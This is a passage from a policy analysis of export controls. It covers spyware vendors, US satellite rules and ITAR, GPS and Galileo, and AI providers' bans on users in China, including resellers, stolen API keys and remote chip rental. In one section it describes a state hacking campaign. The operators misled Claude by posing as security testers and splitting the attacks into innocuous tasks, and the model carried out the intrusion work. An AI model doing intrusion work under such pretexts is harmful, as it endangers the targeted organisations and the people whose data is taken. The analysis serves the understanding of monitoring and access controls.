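The best evidence beyond these two companies comes from a September 2024 report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It covers 435 companies and people in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023, including 49 spyware vendors. Israel accounts for 43.9 per cent of the total, Italy for 13.6 per cent and India for 7.8 per cent. The founders of vendors and suppliers have been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each. Former NSO employees, for instance, founded two other Israeli vendors, QuaDream and Interionet.

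Candiru, which now trades as Saito Tech, changed its name four times between 2016 and 2020. The US Commerce Department listed the company only after these changes, so the listing can't have caused them, and it also covered the company's known aliases. Only seven of the 49 vendors in the data (14.3 per cent) changed their names, compared with 34.4 per cent of holding companies. Renaming makes vendors harder to follow, but most don't appear to rely on it.

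The movement of spyware companies between countries looks like the more serious problem. In 2017 QuaDream set up a company in Cyprus to promote its products in the European Union. Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware, also used Cyprus to enter the European market, and had companies in Ireland and North Macedonia. Countries that belonged to a control regime were not always strict. A European Parliament committee found that Greece, which belongs to both the EU and Wassenaar, had facilitated an export of Predator. A Sudanese militia then abused the spyware.

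Resellers help vendors reach more buyers without relocating. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identified ten resellers or brokers in Mexico alone, some of which appear to have written misleading contracts to hide sales of Pegasus to Mexican government bodies. The Atlantic Council's 2026 *Mythical Beasts* brief on intermediaries adds that resellers often operate where regulation is light, and that some countries serve as "stepping stones" for goods on their way to a third country.

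The trade has not shrunk. Graham and colleagues count 561 companies and people in 46 countries up to the end of 2024. The count includes 130 additions, partly because they searched more widely, but 43 of those were new in 2024. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31. In early 2025 an American company invested in Saito Tech while it was still on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies but not investment in them.

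In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close one gap with a rule extending Entity List controls to the affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule within two months, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS has also added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), which warns that a static list loses value as buyers and sellers switch to new intermediaries.

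By 2023 at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware. Nobody seems to have measured how long the controls delayed any of them. A government that one vendor turns down can go to another, so the delay is probably about as long as it takes to negotiate a new contract.

### What the controls did achieve

Defenders can reply that the controls raised costs, exposed sellers and gave governments a legal way to act against those sellers. They can also argue that it was never realistic to judge the controls by whether they stopped the trade.

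There is decent evidence that these restrictions hurt companies. NSO has spent years trying to get off the Entity List. It hired a new lobbying firm, which in May 2025 requested a White House meeting and arranged visits to Republican lawmakers and their aides. NSO has also publicly distanced itself from its former leaders and owners, according to Tech Policy Press. These efforts suggest that the listing has harmed it. Memento Labs was struggling in 2020, according to Vice, although the 2015 leak may have hurt it as much as losing its licence did.

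The claim that export controls exposed the trade is weaker. Export licences are mostly secret, and the Atlantic Council has recommended that governments publish them. Researchers, journalists and leaks uncovered most of what the public knows about the trade. Publicity could also damage a vendor more than a licensing decision could. The Israeli vendor Equus lost customers after Google named it in 2017 as the maker of a piece of spyware. In April 2023, QuaDream announced that it was closing, days after the Canadian research group Citizen Lab described its spyware and its victims.

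The legal argument is the strongest of the three. Italy could withdraw Hacking Team's licence only because the company needed one. Under the 2021 rule, an American company that knowingly exports a listed tool for an unauthorised break-in can't use the licence exception, so exporting it without a licence is illegal. The United States later imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder and several of its companies, and barred 13 unnamed people connected with the trade from getting visas. These measures help a government that wants to restrain its spyware companies, but not when the government wants the sales or is itself a customer. Of the EU's 27 members, 14 have bought from NSO.

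### A skill that both sides need

Finding a software flaw and proving that it can be exploited is the same work whether the aim is to repair the software or to break in, and people with that skill move between the two sides. *Pegasus creator's Dream targets Latin America's new right* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shalev Hulio, one of NSO's founders, now runs Dream, which sells cyber defence to governments. Export licensing can cover Pegasus, but it can't take away its makers' knowledge.

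Defenders could tolerate the controls only once officials began asking who would receive a tool and for what purpose. Spyware vendors can answer those questions because each has a limited number of customers, nearly all of them governments, and negotiates with them over months. The provider of a hosted model may have millions of users and know little about most of them. A request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's IT department or a gang planning to attack the hospital. The June 2026 dispute over what a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had revealed about Claude Fable 5 arose from the same ambiguity.

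Cutting off users by nationality avoids the drafting problem that the US Bureau of Industry and Security failed to solve in 2015, because nobody has to define a dangerous request. But it has the same fault that commenters found in the bureau's proposed rule, because a foreign engineer who wants to fix a hospital pump loses access along with an attacker.

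## How allies built substitutes for American satellites and GPS

Export controls meant for rivals often bind allies as well, and rich allies can afford to build replacements. Europeans did so twice with American space technology. After the United States tightened its satellite controls in 1999, European manufacturers sold satellites that they advertised as free of controlled American parts. In the same years, the European Union began work on Galileo, its own equivalent of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), even though the United States never cut Europe off from GPS.

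### A rocket crash and a new law

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after take-off. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes joined a committee to review the Chinese investigation. They disagreed with its findings and wrote a report naming two other possible points of failure. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry, the Defense Department concluded that the report very likely led China to the true cause. Satellite rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so Congress feared that the engineers had helped China's missile programme.

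In 1996, the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. Congress reversed this in *Public Law 105-261*, which put all satellites back on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999, along with related items such as fuel and replacement parts. The president could not undo the transfer without another law.

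The remedy did not quite fit the problem. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the companies' Commerce Department licence had never covered information about the rocket, so the lenient rules for satellites hadn't permitted the leak. Other parts of the law addressed the problem more directly. They required a State Department licence for anyone helping to investigate a foreign launch failure, and Defense Department monitors at every stage of a foreign launch. Launches by NATO members and other major allies were exempt from those requirements, but allies had no exemption from the Munitions List, which mattered far more to them.

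### One American chip was enough

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern goods on the Munitions List. Under their "see-through" rule, a listed part stays under State Department control even inside a larger product. A French company that put one listed American chip into a satellite therefore needed US permission to send the whole satellite to a foreign launch site or sell it to a foreign buyer.

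Buying a complete American satellite was slow too. The manufacturer needed a State Department agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, even to prepare a bid. Allied customers went through the same process as customers in countries such as China. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the average wait for an agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The State Department refused only about 1 per cent of the industry's licence applications in those years, and hardly any of the applications for allies. Yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because of the delays. That was equal to about 17 per cent of what they sold abroad.

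Uncertainty about the rules stopped some sales before anyone applied for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), a survey of 3,780 organisations, describes an American company that turned down a chance to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products. The Canadian company said the magnets weren't controlled, but the American company found the rules too hard to interpret. Another company said it was "the supplier of last choice" because allied customers would do anything to avoid ITAR.

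In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which buyers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets without asking the State Department. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space later continued the line. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency (ESA) had directed European firms to non-American suppliers and paid to develop competing products. One result was a new version of a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, with French components in place of American ones.

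A few American companies moved work abroad because of the controls. One very large firm told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it kept a full production line in France for all its non-American business. But only 19 respondents said the controls had led them to move production or research abroad. Much more often, the foreign customer changed its design.

### How much of the market the controls cost

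American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, but the size of the loss depends on what one counts. The Air Force Research Laboratory used industry revenue figures and government launch records:

| US share of the world total | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
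| Geostationary commercial communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The figures for all communications satellites exaggerate the fall in the American share, because in the late 1990s the American companies Iridium and Globalstar launched dozens of small satellites into low orbits, nearly all of them American-made. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are a fairer test because each is a large, expensive purchase. By that measure the American share fell by ten percentage points. The Space Review, an online magazine, gives a much steeper drop, from 83 to 50 per cent of commercial satellite manufacturing, but adds that the export rules were not the only cause.

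The telecommunications industry slumped at the same time. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. It doubted that anyone could say how much of the lost market share was due to the controls. Hoffner gives the slump more weight. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled a large satellite constellation.

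The slump ruined American customers who had mostly bought from American manufacturers, although the Air Force Research Laboratory's figures show world revenue averaging about $10 billion a year both in 1996–1998 and in 2002–2006. A slump that hit all manufacturers equally would not have changed their shares, but this one could explain much of the fall in the first two rows of the table, and less of the fall in geostationary satellites.

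Hoffner has a better argument about timing. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–1998 had therefore been ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were still on the Munitions List. American companies won their 63 per cent share largely under the regime later blamed for their decline. By 2013, with satellites still on the list, their share had reached 69 per cent. The revenue figures include government satellites, so this recovery doesn't show that foreign customers came back. Still, the ten-point loss in geostationary satellites is probably closer to an upper limit on the controls' effect than to an estimate of it. The companies that reported lost sales in government surveys also had an interest in looser rules.

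### The ITAR-free satellites that were not

Over about a decade, Chinese rockets launched roughly half a dozen ITAR-free satellites and payloads built by Thales Alenia Space, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. The State Department suspected that some contained controlled American parts. Its investigation stayed open for more than three years, SpaceNews reported, because the department and the company disagreed about what information the company had to hand over. Thales Alenia Space said the department was adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to block sales to China.

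The company abandoned that position in August 2013. In a statement printed by SpaceNews, it said that American suppliers had been misclassifying their hardware as commercial or dual-use since about 2000. The State Department attributed any violations to the suppliers. One of them, Aeroflex, agreed to pay an $8 million fine. Between 2001 and 2003 it had shipped 100 specially designed radiation-resistant chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, the satellite model sold as ITAR-free, and the chips were later launched from China, SpaceNews reported. Another supplier, Intersil, agreed to pay $10 million over similar exports.

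Thales Alenia Space dropped its ITAR-free satellite line. It had planned to launch Turkmenistan's first communications satellite from China, but it turned out that some of the American components could not be exported there, so it moved the launch to an American Falcon 9 rocket. For about ten years, American chips had got past the export control because the companies that made them labelled them wrongly. The control worked once the State Department enforced it, because the Europeans had not replaced every American part after more than a decade of trying.

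Congress let the president revise the list in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to dual-use control in November 2014, together with hundreds of thousands of parts. Exporters could now send many of these items to NATO members and other close allies without a licence. The see-through rule also stopped applying to certain listed parts once they were built into a dual-use satellite, according to slides by Kevin Wolf, then an assistant secretary of commerce. The ban on exports to China stayed in force and covered foreign satellites containing any American part.

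Hoffner thinks the reform was politically possible because it excluded China. He also lists the controls' effect on China's space programme as a subject for future research. So more than twenty years after Congress acted, there were several surveys of what the controls had cost American companies, but no good measure of how much they had delayed China, their target.

### Selective availability

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out its location from how long the signals from several satellites take to arrive. Anyone can use these signals for free, so the US military, which runs GPS, can't cut off a single user the way an AI company can close an account. To deny access, it has to degrade the civilian signal for everyone or jam it within a particular area.

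From 1990 to 2000 the US military degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide by adding small, changing errors, mainly to the broadcast time. It called this selective availability. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by about 30 metres. The positions civilian receivers gave could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. American and allied military receivers had keys that removed the errors.

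Civilians soon found a way around the error in GPS signals. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US government itself ran a network of these stations through the Coast Guard.

President Clinton switched off selective availability in early May 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. He said the United States had shown it could deny the signal region by region if its security required. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have selective availability. Regional jamming doesn't depend on that feature, so the United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS in a war zone.

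### Why Europe paid for Galileo

The European Commission's *Galileo* (February 1999) proposed a European satellite navigation system while selective availability was still on. The strategic case, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, was that Europe depended on GPS and, to a lesser extent, Russia's GLONASS, but controlled neither. A later Commission paper warned that civilians might lose the GPS signal during a crisis because the system was mainly military, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*. The paper also complained that nobody guaranteed the signal or accepted responsibility if it failed.

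The European Commission had commercial ambitions for Galileo from the start. CORDIS's *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission* (1999), an EU news notice, reports that the Commission wanted a system that would set the industry standard for the new century. In a later paper, the Commission accused the United States of preaching free competition while trying to avoid it. The Commission's *Annexes to COM(2007)534* (2007) also presents Galileo as a way for Europe to win and keep a substantial share of the satellite navigation market and create skilled jobs.

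ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason for building Galileo and compares it to two 1970s projects, the Ariane rocket and Airbus. The comparison suggests that allies build substitutes both when access is restricted and when it isn't. Europe developed Ariane partly because the United States would launch a Franco-German communications satellite only if its owners did not use it commercially. Europe created Airbus to compete with American aircraft manufacturers, who were happy to sell to Europe.

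Official statements are weak evidence of motive, since a government that wants contracts for its own companies has good reason to talk about independence. The timing is better evidence. The US removed the most practical complaint about GPS in May 2000, when it ended selective availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian signals. European governments still approved the money for Galileo's development in March 2002, over objections from the US Defense Department, so poor accuracy can't have been their main reason for building it.

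The European Commission had planned for a private consortium to pay most of the cost of deploying Galileo and earn it back from users. In October 2004 the Commission's vice-president, Loyola de Palacio, said there were "no more obstacles" to the next phases, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO* (2004). Less than three years later, the Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) asked for a political decision on how to proceed, because negotiations with the consortium had stalled. The companies did not want to bear the risk of selling a service that was free through GPS.

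The EU decided to pay for all of Galileo, so the hope of commercial profit had evidently not been enough to get it built. The fear of losing GPS explains why Europe chose to duplicate a service it already had for free. Governments may also have wanted the jobs and contracts, which public money provides whether or not the service earns anything, and they argued hard over which countries' companies would get the work. But they could have created jobs and contracts by funding many other projects.

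Washington never carried out that threat against Europe and usually did not even make it, but its ability to do so was enough to lead allies to build substitutes. Clinton's decision in 2000 changed how the United States used GPS, but the United States still controlled the system, and a later president could have reversed the decision. An AI provider or government that restores access after a cutoff has the same difficulty reassuring users. Allied governments that began or enlarged national AI programmes after June 2026 did so after an actual cutoff.

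### How long it took, and who never tried

Galileo was supposed to be fully working in 2008. Its first test satellite reached orbit in December 2005, and Galileo began initial public services in December 2016, almost eighteen years after the Commission's proposal. By 2020 the EU had budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller European system that corrects GPS signals. China launched the first satellite of its own system, BeiDou, in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Russia had a full GLONASS constellation in 1995, let it decay to a handful of working satellites, and did not restore it until 2011.

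The United States lost less from Galileo than its early opposition suggests. In 2004 it reached an agreement with the EU on compatible signals, which also let American forces jam Galileo's open signal without jamming their own military one. Most new phones use several systems at once. When a fault shut Galileo down for almost a week in July 2019, receivers relied on GPS and the others. The United States did lose the power to deny satellite navigation by withholding GPS alone, because an enemy with an ordinary receiver can switch to BeiDou.

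GPS was also easier to replace than a frontier AI model would be, because it improved slowly. A European system designed around 2000 was still useful in 2016. A national AI model that took even three years to build would be far behind the frontier when it was finished, although it might match the model its government had feared losing access to.

Most American allies never tried to replace GPS. Canada and Australia kept relying on it. Japan built a regional system, but designed it to improve GPS over Japan and its surroundings. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but lost access to the system's encrypted government service when it left the EU. It studied building its own global system and dropped the idea in 2020. Even in satellites, where European manufacturers already had decades of experience, few customers stopped buying from American suppliers entirely. Canada, Japan, France, Britain and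 Germany were still the leading foreign markets for American space exporters in the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey.

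## Company bans on users in China, and access through third countries

OpenAI and Anthropic were closing the accounts of users in China well before the US government ordered anything similar. Their bans are the longest test so far of revoking access, and many banned users still reach the models through other people's accounts.

### From blocking addresses to checking owners

China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers used its models anyway. In June 2024 the company emailed developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places. Shi (2024), in *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, gives the starting date as 9 July and reports that the block covered Hong Kong and Macao as well as the mainland. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024), OpenAI was enforcing an existing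 policy, and it was unclear why it acted when it did. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with their own models, posted notices inviting the developers to switch, so ordinary programmers who lost access had an alternative, though probably a weaker one.

Blocking Chinese internet addresses does not stop a Chinese company from getting access through an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese companies had kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. It argues that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where its staff work or what they prefer. Such companies could also use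 Claude to train competing models.

When the rule came out, an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The real loss would be smaller if some barred customers came back through resellers, since resellers often pay Anthropic too.

### What a provider can check, and whom it misses

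Location is the easiest thing to check, because every request carries an internet address that usually reveals a country. But the provider sees only the address of the last machine the request passed through, so a request relayed by a server in Japan appears to come from Japan. Location checks can also flag the wrong people. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received one of OpenAI's warnings and tried to comply, but could not find out which of several API keys (codes that identify the customer sending a request) OpenAI was objecting to. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team said that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was a small program running on Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites.

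Payment details are a little harder to fake. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic asks new users for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. But these details only show who is paying, and a reseller can pay Anthropic in dollars from abroad while collecting yuan from customers in China.

An ownership check works on companies that answer honestly or appear in public registers, but fails when the link is hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from the previous eight months, says that the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The check also can't screen individuals, since they have no owner.

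In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, says no other major consumer AI provider had done. The check establishes who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards. Qian describes a trade in which people, many of them in poorer countries, pass such checks on a stranger's behalf and may later find that their faces have been used for fraud. Anthropic also doesn't check everyone. Qian says she has used Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

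The remaining evidence is how an account behaves. Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong to one network, and runs classifiers (programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary) on what users send. These checks are the only ones that don't depend on what customers say about themselves. They work best against heavy, repetitive use, and badly against a programmer in China whose requests look like any other programmer's.

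Stolen API keys get past most of these checks because the account belongs to a customer who qualifies. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, with traffic that blended in with the owners' own. A provider could demand documents from everyone and close accounts on slight suspicion, but most of the people it inconvenienced would be legitimate customers.

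### How big the resale market is

In April 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that after American AI companies tightened their checks, Chinese companies kept their access to the models by going through resellers and intermediaries abroad. One reseller serves Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two of China's leading universities, and advertises to people whom American AI companies have repeatedly banned. Another claims more than 20,000 customers. A wholesaler supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of API use a day. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

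At $1 million a day, the wholesaler alone would handle $365 million of use a year, about as much as Anthropic expected to give up under its ownership rule. The comparison is rough, because the wholesaler's total may include other companies' models, and some of the committee's figures come from the resellers' own advertising. But even if the true figure were a third of $365 million, the wholesaler's sales would be large compared with the business that the rule was supposed to end.

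The committee overstates the Chinese state's access to prompts sent through these resellers. It says that entities answerable to the state can access every prompt because the traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, but a network carrier normally can't read encrypted traffic. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reseller can read the prompts because it has to decrypt each request before passing it on. The state would have to get the prompts from the resellers, and there is a real risk that it could pressure them to hand the prompts over.

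Most buyers aren't rival laboratories; Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists. She finds that they usually pay 70 to 90 per cent less than Anthropic's official price, although a ban normally raises prices. Fraud explains some of the discount, since resellers may get accounts with stolen cards. Some may also come from selling records of customers' conversations, but Qian couldn't confirm how common that is. Resellers also break Chinese rules that require AI services to register, but she judges that Beijing has little interest in stopping them.

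She also points out that in April 2026 Singapore used Claude more per head than any other country, which may partly reflect users in China connecting through Singapore. This is weak evidence, because Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure, based on published research. It examined the code released with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a hosted model, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search for the same resellers' addresses identified 17 services used in 187 papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where providers restrict access. These researchers published their code under their own names, which suggests that the practice has become fairly ordinary. The figures don't measure use outside research.

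#### Many buyers get a weaker model

Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular resellers, comparing their answers with those from the official APIs. Of the 24 model connections they examined, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent right through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

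Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2026 with 20 resellers and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each reseller questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price behaved differently from the real model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, that difference could be due to chance. The sample also left out resellers without an English website, and all the requests came from the United States, so it represents the reselling business in general better than the part that serves China. When the team retested 35 combinations of reseller and model a couple of weeks later, seven had changed from passing to failing or the reverse.

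So counting sales exaggerates how much frontier capability gets through, because some people who think they are using Claude are using a cheaper model with a false label. A barred buyer can't easily run the test that Wu and colleagues ran, because it needs official answers for comparison. But a hacking team will soon find out whether the model can do the job, and can go to another reseller if it can't. Casual users are more likely to put up with the substitute, so the fraud probably degrades access least for the people the bans are mainly meant to stop.

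Fifteen of the 17 reseller services in Zhang and colleagues' study belonged to people who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. Such closures haven't shrunk the market much. Most participants handle only one step, such as supplying accounts or finding customers, so when a provider shuts one operator down, the others keep working. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

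### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented failure of the bans, and the best argument for keeping models hosted, is the espionage campaign by the Chinese state group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks after it announced the ownership rule. The thirty or so targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

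Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how human operators and Claude divided the work. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several every second. It mostly used free programs that security testers use every day, but its speed and number of targets were new.

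The ban failed to keep a Chinese state group away from Claude. It may have delayed the group, but not enough to prevent a large operation. Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got its accounts. It says when it detected the activity but not when the activity began, so outsiders can't work out how long the group had access.

But the group was working on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic eventually detected it from the volume and persistence of its requests. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, warned organisations that had been attacked and passed information to the authorities. It could also see which intrusions had succeeded and which of Claude's reported successes were false. If the group had run an open-weight model instead, the victims would have had to notice the intruders themselves. They might have done so, since Britain's National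 Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to spot, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But each of the thirty organisations would have had to detect the attack on its own, without knowing about the others.

The operators had already stolen files from some victims before being detected, and closing their accounts could not bring those files back. There was also evidence that the operators had given other teams their access to compromised networks, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

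#### The groups that came after

Closing the accounts didn't stop other Chinese hackers from using Claude either. Anthropic reports a later operation, GTG-10007, by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who were probably in Changsha, in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations and took student records from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also ran a separate programme that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, and found several. Anthropic also caught a Russian-speaking espionage group, working from another country it doesn't serve, that had targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic disrupted both operations after some of the damage was done.

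Qian doubts that monitoring can do much when requests come through a reseller. The provider sees the reseller's address rather than the user's, and an attacker can spread a harmful task over several accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. She is right that this makes identification harder, but she overstates the problem when she says that the reseller, rather than the provider, controls the running of the model. The provider still runs the model, receives every prompt and produces every answer. Anthropic says that it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting. Monitoring through a reseller is evidently possible, since the cases Anthropic has published include a dating-app fraud that used Chinese resellers to keep up its supply of accounts.

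Everything public about these campaigns comes from the ones that Anthropic caught, so nobody can say whether it catches most such groups or only a few. The company also has an obvious interest in presenting hosted models as safer.

If the ban had worked perfectly in 2025, GTG-1002 would have had to use another model, perhaps one that nobody could monitor. That would have helped if the other model was so much weaker that the campaign failed. But if it was nearly as good, the ban would have barely hindered the hackers and would have deprived defenders of their only warning. As open-weight models improve, a provider gains less by removing hackers from its service, and it may gain more by quietly leaving an account open for a few days to see what they are after.

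Exclusion seems to work better when a model has few customers. Anthropic says a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed. In the hacking cases it reviewed, Anthropic found no malicious use of its two strongest model families, Fable and Mythos. The Mythos models aren't open to the general public, while Fable is widely available but has stricter safeguards against hacking. These are the company's own findings and cover only what it detected. They fit the rest of the evidence, because a provider can examine a few hundred vetted customers far more closely than everyone outside China.

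### Moving the company abroad

If a ban depends only on a company's location, the company can get around it by opening an office elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Anthropic's ownership rule is meant to prevent this, and it does make the ban harder to evade, because the company would also have to change its owners.

Suppose a large Chinese technology group sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore. The rule bars the subsidiary. Two engineers then leave the group, start their own company in Singapore and sell 60 per cent of it to American investors. Their company passes the 50 per cent test, even if they have brought their old colleagues and contacts with them. Anthropic could still refuse it, since the rule also covers ownership arrangements that put a company under the control of a barred country. But Anthropic would need to know a good deal about the company to judge this, and it has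 no power to demand the documents.

Whether that second company's access undermines the ban depends on the ban's purpose. A firm that is mostly American-owned and has its staff outside China may be reasonably safe if the concern is that Beijing can give orders to Chinese companies. But changing the shareholders does little to stop engineers from taking what they learn back to a Chinese laboratory.

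### Renting the chips instead of buying them

Chinese laboratories have also turned to third countries for computing power, because US law has long restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly installing about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, while the cloud company's hardware had been worth about $100 million before the deal. The Chinese companies used domestic chips mostly to run finished models, which is less demanding than training new ones.

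The US already restricted chip exports by company ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this still applied. ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries therefore could not buy the chips without a licence. But another company could buy them and rent ByteDance remote access to them, because the rule covered who received the chips, and the House committee found no restriction on using them remotely.

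#### What the November 2026 rule licenses

BIS announced a rule against this arrangement on 16 November 2026, and it has been in force since 19 November. BIS issued it without the usual public comment period. The rule still works by controlling chip exports, but a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use directly.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new restrictions with two main parts. One restricts exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips to data centres. Its stated aim is to keep companies based in arms-embargoed countries, of which there are more than twenty, including China, Iran and North Korea, from training advanced models on American chips. In practice, it targets Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power abroad. Chip exporters and data centres now have to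 investigate their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly.

The other part covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an embargo. Sales of advanced AI chips there now need a licence, whoever the buyer is, because the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of the chips being diverted unusually high. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get one.

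Like Anthropic in 2025, BIS is asking who owns the customer. BIS should find this easier to establish, because a data centre that rents out thousands of chips for months signs a contract with its tenant and usually knows what the tenant does, while Anthropic's customers can open an account in minutes. A project with 36,000 chips also needs a building and a large supply of electricity, and is difficult to move if somebody objects.

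#### Moonshot's estimate

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

A longer interval adds up. If Moonshot brought out the same series of models at either speed, each one would be later than the last:

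| Model in the series | At six-month intervals | At twelve-month intervals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 36 | 18 months |
| Fourth | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

The real delay would probably grow more slowly than this, because a company with a year between releases can put more into each one, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Even so, a six-month delay on the first model is far longer than any delay the account bans seem to have caused a determined user.

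It is also a forecast from unnamed people, and the rule had been in force for only a week when the newspaper published the story. The rule requires licences, and BIS may grant some. It is also unclear what will happen to chips already installed abroad. BIS said in its May guidance that data centres could keep using chips they had received without the proper licence for the time being. Data centres may also prefer to change their tenants. The Business Times reported that some in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

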